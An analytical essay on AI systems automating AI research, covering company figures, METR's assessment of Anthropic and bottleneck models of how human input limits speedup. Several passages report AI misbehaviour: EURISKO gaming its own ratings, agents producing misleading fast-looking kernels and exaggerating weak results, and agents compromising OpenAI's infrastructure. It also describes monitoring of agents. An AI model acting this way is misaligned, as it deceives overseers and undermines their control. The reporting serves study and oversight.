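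Letting a system influence its own score is risky. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in 1981, wrote and rated its own problem-solving rules. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of self-improving AI, recounts that one rule got a nearly perfect rating by adding its name to other rules' discoveries.

AIDE² behaved better when a scoring program crashed. The agent repaired it instead of exploiting the fault. Srikanth and colleagues also measured how often agents wrote GPU kernels that looked fast in isolation but gave little benefit in real training. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for AIDE_human. With only 38 cases, the final agent and AIDE_human differ by about three kernels, and a 32% rate of misleading results is still high.

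Few tests let an AI system choose its own measures. One exception is FrontierML, a set of 25 machine-learning challenges that gives agents 12 hours to devise their own experiments and metrics. All five models tested fell short of the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*. So far, the evidence that AI systems can find structure once people have set the goal is much stronger than the evidence that they can set useful goals themselves.

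### How much of AI research adds structure?

If AI systems remained poor at inventing structure, the effect on AI research would depend on how much of that research consists of inventing structure. Liu, Harmon and Zhang (2026) offer a rough measure in *Sci-Reasoning*. They collected 3,819 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or special attention between 2023 and 2025. A language model identified the earlier work behind each paper and described how the new idea grew out of it. Language models then grouped these descriptions into 15 patterns of thinking and assigned each paper a main one.

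The most common pattern, found in 24.2% of the papers, was to turn a limitation of existing methods into a new way of posing the problem. Bringing in ideas from another field accounted for 18.0%, and changing how a model represents its subject for 10.5%. The pattern closest to building in domain structure was injecting structural bias, at 5.7%, or roughly 220 papers.

That figure probably underestimates how often structure matters. A paper that brings stability theory from control engineering into reinforcement learning also adds structure, but it is counted under ideas from another field. Some of the work on representations adds structure too. Counting all three patterns gives 34%, which is certainly too high, since many of those papers contain nothing specific to one subject. The true share is somewhere in between, but it is hard to decide which papers should count. The labels also come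 from language models, and the researchers checked the method closely on only 30 papers that they knew well.

A share of papers doesn't measure a share of progress either, because some ideas matter much more than others. Computer vision, for example, relied on convolution for about thirty years. Published papers are also a poor sample of AI companies' work, much of which goes into data, infrastructure and large training runs.

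Liu, Harmon and Zhang also tested whether models could have come up with the ideas themselves. Given the earlier work behind a paper, the best model predicted the paper's direction up to 49% of the time. But someone had already picked out the five to ten earlier papers that mattered, whereas a researcher starting a new project has to find them among thousands.

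## What work do people still do in AI research?

In late 2026, people still choose the goals of AI research and make the final decisions, while AI systems do much of the work in between. Inventing a method is only one part of the process. If a team wants a language model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations, someone has to decide that the problem is worth the computing time, think of a remedy, design an experiment to test it, write the code and run it. Someone then has to work out what the results mean, check that they are real, and decide whether to release the new version.

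The most detailed evidence comes from figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 about their own research. Both companies sell the systems they describe, and outsiders can check few of the numbers.

### Writing the code

AI has taken over more of the programming than of other work in AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is based on lines of code, regardless of their quality.

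Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had already said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Google was probably not far ahead of Anthropic, since the two companies may have counted differently. When a programmer accepts a suggested ending for a half-typed line, for example, one company might count the ending as AI-written and another might credit the programmer with the whole line. Neither percentage measures who decided what the code should do.

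Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded without correction on the most open-ended programming problems 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These figures rely on another copy of Claude to judge which sessions succeeded. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers, and within about two hours it had traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

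OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices. Running time is a poor measure of output, since an agent can spend hours on something that a person would do in minutes, or the reverse. But researchers also ask one another for less help. Fewer people attend the office hours that several teams set up for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and one team has stopped holding them.

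### Designing and running experiments

Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. As in Karpathy's autoresearch, people set the goal and decide how to score it in advance.

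Claude did more of the design in Anthropic's project on training a model with a weaker model's labels. Claude agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with each other. After a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing, they scored 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the human researchers. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

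In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the model GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

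By OpenAI's definition, though, a person still directs the intern. Over six months, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. It is hard to say how much expertise this required, because the count doesn't distinguish correcting a file name from keeping the whole project from failing.

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments, and the number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Agents may not be the main cause, because the company's computing power has grown a great deal since 2025.

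### Choosing goals and thinking of ideas

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Its data on agent use support this, but only weakly. The company sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced, but planning takes few words even when people do it. A manager can choose between two projects in one sentence, while the code for either may run to thousands of lines. Agents may also influence decisions through the analyses that people read beforehand.

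Anthropic tested a smaller kind of choice, the next step in an investigation. In sessions where its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a model did badly on a benchmark, it found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

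The comparison favours the models, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it covers only moments when the researcher chose badly. Suppose researchers choose badly in ten of every 100 decisions. A model that does better in 64% of those ten would improve about six decisions, but it would lose that advantage if it chose worse in seven of the other 90, which the test did not cover. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models faced the same kind of situation, though with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

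Bigger ideas are harder to test. Neither model in Epoch AI's InnovationEval found a technique comparable to the one humans found, and Anthropic accepts that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals. But it argues that progress rarely depends on great new ideas. Inventions like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Anthropic says Claude does well.

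Anthropic also suggests that models may acquire good research judgement after lacking it for a while, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. This is possible, but there are many written explanations of jokes, while companies rarely publish their reasons for funding one research plan over another. A model inside a company could learn from internal records of these decisions, although many would show only what happened to the chosen plan. Anthropic says it is unclear whether current training methods can produce this kind of judgement.

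### Interpreting and checking results

AI systems already interpret many results, as Claude did when it traced the crashing training jobs to one setting. People mainly decide which findings to trust and when to give up on an approach. This work grows as agents produce more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents write. Employees have responded by building tools that show what the agents are doing, and by supervising the process instead of reading all of it.

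AI does part of the checking too. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before the company accepts it. Anthropic ran the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs.

*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's figures, shows that people do little of the supervision directly. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most widely used internal platform. Automated monitors covered all agent activity and blocked 0.002% of it, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. That is at most one human review a week for every 600 agents. This may be enough if the monitors pick out the right cases, but outsiders can't tell unless Anthropic publishes how often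 the monitors catch known misbehaviour or lets independent testers try to get past them.

These checks look for faulty code and dangerous actions. They don't judge whether the research is good, which matters because the InnovationEval models tend to exaggerate weak results. Even AI's ordinary office work still needs correction. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

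### Anthropic's automation index

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Its automation index grades the work by Claude's role, and the top three grades are "collaborates", "leads" and "fully autonomous". In August, Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from under 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, and did none of the work fully autonomously.

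Claude therefore had a collaborating role in between 64% and 74% of the work, far more than it led. Full autonomy is a separate grade, so the work Claude led could still involve people.

The main weakness is that Claude produced most of the ratings. A model might overestimate its own part in a shared task, or misread a conversation in which a researcher gave a short but crucial instruction. If Claude wrongly rated one in ten collaborative tasks as led by Claude, seven or eight of the 26 percentage points would come from mistakes. Such mistakes would not easily explain the whole rise since February unless they had also become more common. Park says an outside check would need a shared method and a test of Claude's ratings by independent evaluators or another company's model. Anthropic says it will give evaluators from several organisations access to its systems and data, and that they will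 monitor measures like this one.

Even with perfect ratings, the index would be hard to interpret because it measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much that work matters. Claude could lead 99% of the work while people did only the remaining 1%, choosing what to study.

METR spent 11 weeks examining AI's role at Anthropic. Globaia, which summarises the findings, reports that AI speeds up the company's progress mainly by helping researchers and does not yet work autonomously on the most important parts. This fits the index, where collaboration is much more common than leadership. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. Readers therefore can't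 retrace much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

Staff surveys are even less reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic believes the real figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) also questioned an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get, found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and recommended a larger sample with more detailed response options.

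### Does being needed make people central?

According to the argument for a human limit, people will remain central to AI progress. "Central" might mean that research cannot continue without people, that it employs many of them, or that they decide its direction. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

OpenAI had 262 physicians write marking criteria for its HealthBench benchmark. It needed their medical knowledge, but they were a tiny fraction of the doctors whose work a medical model could change, and writing the criteria gave them no say over which model OpenAI released or how hospitals used it. Far more expert contractors write training data, but they don't control the companies' plans either. If AI always needed human knowledge in this form, people would remain necessary without having much influence.

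AI research can need people without creating many jobs at AI companies. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions make up a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hiring, though the number of junior hires could still be rising if senior hiring is growing faster. Over the same period, the company made much more use of AI agents, whose interactive working hours outnumbered employees' by six to one in August. According to The Information, human internships at OpenAI are likely to be scarce.

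Companies could later regret hiring fewer beginners. Anthropic says its employees usually start by carrying out tasks that others have specified, then design their own approach to a goal, and finally decide which problems are worth solving. If people learn good judgement by doing the earlier work, and AI takes over that work, fewer people will acquire the judgement that AI still lacks. The shortage might not appear for years, and AI research may no longer need human judgement by then. Companies could train beginners differently, for example by having them criticise AI agents' research plans.

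Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement rather than technical expertise in a particular domain. This seems to count against the view that domain knowledge will keep people central, since judgement about goals differs from knowledge of, for example, a molecule's symmetries. But Anthropic mostly builds software, and a chemical company whose process data are secret might still want a chemist who knows its reactors.

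A company's directors can cancel a project that none of them could carry out, because they have authority over its money and computers. OpenAI used this kind of authority on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The people who ordered the pause needed to know that something was wrong, but they did not need to be better than the agents at AI research.

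When a company restricts one model, it can move the computing power to others. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security for Astra, a model that it suspected of having critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of graphics chips assigned to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the reduction.

Under some proposals, AI companies would agree to keep people in control even if AI research no longer needed their knowledge or help. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing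 the frontier*, responds for Anthropic that companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, though he sees drawbacks in relying on loss. One is that it leaves out what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

Some people want governments involved because a company can easily break a voluntary promise when a competitor is catching up. According to Park, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI says the law should require companies to report publicly on their progress towards self-improving AI. A reporting rule would give outsiders information but no power to stop development, so lawmakers would have to add that power separately.

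However, control without any understanding would be of little use. A manager who approves every plan because there is no time to read it can refuse a plan but has little reason to. People who supervise AI research therefore still need some knowledge, mainly enough to recognise a bad result or a dangerous action. They might get part of that knowledge from other AI systems, as Anthropic does with its automated reviewers, as long as those systems don't share the faults they are looking for.

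Researchers also have leverage if a laboratory cannot make progress without them, because they can slow a project they consider dangerous by refusing to work on it. Once agents can replace them, refusing would do much less to slow the project. The researchers would then lose this leverage, although directors and governments would keep their legal powers.

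## How much would a need for human input slow AI progress?

How much human work slows AI progress depends first on what share of AI research and engineering humans still do.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share a of the work s times as fast. The unaffected work still takes 1 − a and the faster work now takes a/s, so the whole project speeds up by

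1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

If AI speeds up 90% of the work by a factor of 20, the project takes 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145 of its original time, a speedup of about 6.9 times. Even if that 90% took no time, the remaining 10% would limit the speedup to 10 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Gain if that share goes 20 times as fast | Gain if it takes no time |
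|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |

METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. As the table shows, doing just half of the work instantly would double the pace. The table also shows why forecasts differ so much. Two people who put the human share at 5% and 1% agree almost completely about what AI can do, but their estimates imply maximum speedups of 20 times and 100 times.

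The formula assumes that every project needs the same fixed list of tasks, that nobody can replace a slow task with a fast one, and that nothing from one project is useful in the next. These assumptions tend to make its results too pessimistic. But it also assumes that people whose tasks AI has taken over can help with the remaining tasks, which can make its results too optimistic.

### Reuse, better models and easier fields

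Setting up The AI Engineer, the system that designed a floating wind-turbine foundation, took about three person-months, or about 65 working days. If the system produced 100 designs, the set-up time would average about two-thirds of a day per design, compared with 65 days if it produced only one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer needs 60 days to produce such a concept by hand, and that each automated design still needs one day of checking. The first automated design then takes 66 days of human work, six more than designing by hand. Ten designs take 75 days instead of 600, and a hundred take 165 days instead of 6,000, which is about a 36-fold gain. The gain can't exceed 60-fold, however many designs follow, because each one still needs its day of checking.

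Better models can reduce both the set-up and the checking. If the human share of a kind of work started at 10% and halved every year, the maximum gain would rise from 10-fold to 80-fold in three years. The share may not fall that smoothly, since the last tasks left are probably the hardest to automate.

Researchers can also move to fields where AI needs less from them. For example, AI might cut the human work per project from one unit to 0.01 in mathematics and 0.5 in laboratory chemistry. If the world needs one chemistry project for every mathematics project, each pair would take 0.51 units of human work instead of 2, and output would rise to 3.9 times its old level. If mathematical results could fully substitute for chemical ones, everybody could switch to mathematics and output would rise to 100 times its old level. The actual gain would lie between these, because mathematics can replace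 some laboratory work but not all the work needed to cure a disease.

### When one task holds up the rest

A laboratory of ten people, in which each result takes nine person-days of analysis and one at an instrument, would produce one result per working day. If AI makes the analysis 20 times as fast, each result takes only 1.45 days of human work, and the laboratory could produce 6.9 a day, provided all ten people can run experiments and there are enough instruments for them. If only one person can run experiments, the laboratory still produces one result a day, because the analysts have to wait for that person.

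Scientists already report something like this. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI's output. The basic formula leaves out this new verification work. If it equals 5% of the original workload, the gain in the 90% example falls from 6.9 to 5.1.

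Economists call tasks complements when more of one cannot easily make up for a lack of another. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when the tasks depend heavily on each other. A standard formula for two equally important inputs, machine work M and human work H, is

output = (½M^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Suppose both start at 1, and M then becomes unlimited. If σ is 0.5, output can only double. If σ is 0.8, it can grow to 16 times its starting level, and if σ is 0.9, to 512 times. At σ = 1 there is no limit. A modest disagreement about how much tasks depend on each other can therefore matter more than a large disagreement about how good AI will become.

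*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) reports an estimate by the Stanford economist Charles Jones of what strong dependence would mean for the whole economy: automating all cognitive labour, about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%. The bottleneck formula gives the same result with a = 1/3 and no time needed for the automated part, since 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. The paper also cites a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4% above its normal path after 20 years of automation and 19% above after 40. The gains are small in these "weak links" models because the slowest-improving tasks hold back everything else.

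Agrawal and his colleagues have a more generous model of science. They multiply four productivity terms, one each for question generation, idea generation, design and testing, so a tenfold gain in design raises scientific output tenfold even if testing gets no faster. This makes sense when AI improves the designs so that each test is more likely to succeed, but not when it only adds thousands more designs to test. They also assume that human judgement stays necessary for around ten years, so we can't use their model to find out whether it will.

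### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Formulas can't establish how much AI has sped up AI research. The best outside evidence comes from METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

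METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

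METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

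That last finding is the most relevant to human input and the hardest to check. The evidence Anthropic removed includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, and readers would need these to judge whether people are slowing the work. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

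Two other details bear on how much weight the estimate deserves. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. So the company's own data pointed to nearly the same figure. On the other hand, the public evidence for a lasting change of pace depends on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and no other change. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

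The estimate also mainly covers tasks with clear answers, for which somebody has already supplied a test. It is strong evidence that the need for people has not stopped AI from speeding up this kind of progress, but much weaker evidence about fields that don't yet have tests.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

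Models improve because companies use more training computation and researchers find better algorithms. If algorithms normally provide half of the improvement, and training computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If algorithms provide two-thirds, their progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the overall rate and about AI's part in it.

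Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in the form

algorithmic progress = √(labour × computation for experiments).

If AI increases only the labour, labour has to rise by the square of the desired gain, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping that pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore suggests that the increase in labour today may be about 10 times, but considers this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

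Under the bottleneck formula, a tenfold gain requires AI to have taken over at least 90% of researchers' former work. According to Anthropic's automation index, Claude led only 26% of the work in August. Even if Claude did that part instantly, the gain would be at most 1.35 times. Most of a tenfold gain would therefore have to come from work that people and Claude do together. This is possible, but having to rely on it is a reason to suspect that the tenfold figure is too high.

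Cotra's square-root formula has σ = 1, so it sets no limit on what extra labour can achieve. With σ = 0.5, unlimited labour could only double algorithmic progress, which is too little to double progress overall. So if METR's estimate is right, either labour can make up for scarce experiments fairly well, or AI also helps researchers learn more from each experiment. Past data do not show which is true. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied four AI companies and found that labour and computation could easily substitute for each other in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

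### Anthropic's scenarios for science

Anthropic published *How scientists use Claude* (2026) on the same day that METR's assessment appeared. The study covers August and September 2026 and combines 207,049 research sessions with Claude, a survey of 528 researchers, and an economic model.

Researchers' use of Claude suggests that human work remains in gathering data, doing physical tasks and generating ideas. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for only about 12% of sessions. Writing takes 16% of the time and accounts for 32% of sessions in the ordinary Claude app. Researchers hardly used Claude for most physical tasks. They also used it little for generating ideas, which they rated among the most important parts of their work.

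The study then estimates what would happen if researchers used AI for everything it can already do. AI would take over 27% to 52% of the hours a new piece of research needs, with a median of 38%, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. Output would reach 2.02 times its present level in statistics and 1.96 times in computer science. By the simple formula, which gives similar numbers, removing 38% of the hours speeds research up 1.6 times and removing 52% speeds it up 2.1 times.

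If AI automated every stage that isn't physical, output in these two fields could rise 15 to 16 times. By the same formula, about 6% or 7% of the present work would remain. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that laboratory work keeps the gains in biology and chemistry smaller. If people still had to gather all data by hand, a typical field could go at most 3.5 times as fast (1/0.286). That limit is too low for many fields because some data gathering happens online.

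Anthropic's researchers present these results as scenarios, not forecasts. The results rely on a language model's ratings of what AI can do, and the program that sorted the sessions chose the right task only 69% of the time in a test on artificial transcripts, though its errors mattered less for broad categories. The study's time shares also leave out teaching, peer review and other duties, which take up 63% of a researcher's time. The two-fold gain here is quite different from METR's because METR estimated how fast one company's models have been improving, while this study estimates what scientists could produce if they used AI fully.

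### How forecasting models treat human input

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has one of the most detailed treatments of research judgement, which it calls research taste. In the model it published in December 2025, coding labour and computation together determine how many experiments a company can run, and research judgement determines how much the company learns from each one. AI first automates the coding and later surpasses people in judgement. A company whose models write perfect code but choose experiments badly therefore speeds up only until it runs short of computation.

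In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, start from AI that can already do all of AI research, so the human share is zero. The pace of progress from there depends largely on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, even with no new chips. They think there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A need for human-supplied structure would delay the point at which these calculations apply, but would not change them.

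GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, models the whole economy. The share of tasks that AI can do grows with the computation and software behind it. Tasks are complements, so people move to the ones AI can't do yet, and those tasks limit growth. This resembles Jones's weak links, although AI takes over tasks much faster in GATE's main scenarios. GATE doesn't model research judgement separately.

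None of these models represents domain structure explicitly. If a company buys a thousand training environments, for example, the effect can only appear as general progress in software. Cotra's formula gives a rough idea of how including domain structure would change the results. With labour and experiments as the only inputs, each with a weight of 0.5, ten times the labour makes algorithmic progress 10^0.5 = 3.2 times as fast. If domain structure is added as a third input with a weight of 0.2, and the other two weights are reduced to 0.4, the speedup falls to 10^0.4 = 2.5 times when people supply no more structure than before. It rises to 10^0.6 = 4.0 times if AI can produce structure as fast as it does other research work.

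So a moderate need for structure slows progress only moderately, and can even speed it up once AI meets that need. But if structure is a strict requirement with no substitute, multiplying labour by ten achieves nothing until people supply more structure. METR's estimate makes a strict requirement unlikely for Anthropic's research, but does not rule it out, because AI companies have also been spending heavily on new environments and expert data. The model would also have to treat reusable structure, such as simulators, as a stock that can grow even if people never work any faster.

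### A lower speed or a permanent ceiling?

Forecasts of when people will stop being necessary are decades apart, partly because they concern different events. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of the year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047.

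Those later dates are for when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. If AI lagged in just one of those occupations, that would delay the milestone, even if AI had taken over AI research long before. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's assessment and the autumn's results in mathematics. Near-term expectations had been too low as well. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

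Extrapolations like Todd's have the opposite weakness, because the last few per cent of the work may be the slowest to automate. Cotra points out that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That would require the share of the work that only people can do to keep shrinking. If that share stayed at 10%, progress could never be more than ten times as fast, however good the models became at everything else.

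A need for human input would slow AI progress without permanently limiting how far it can go. Suppose that fully automated research would make ten years of progress in one year, and that waiting for people cuts this to three years of progress per year. The same ten years of progress would then take three years and four months. Progress would stop permanently only if it required some structure that AI systems could neither learn nor create, and that people could not supply either.
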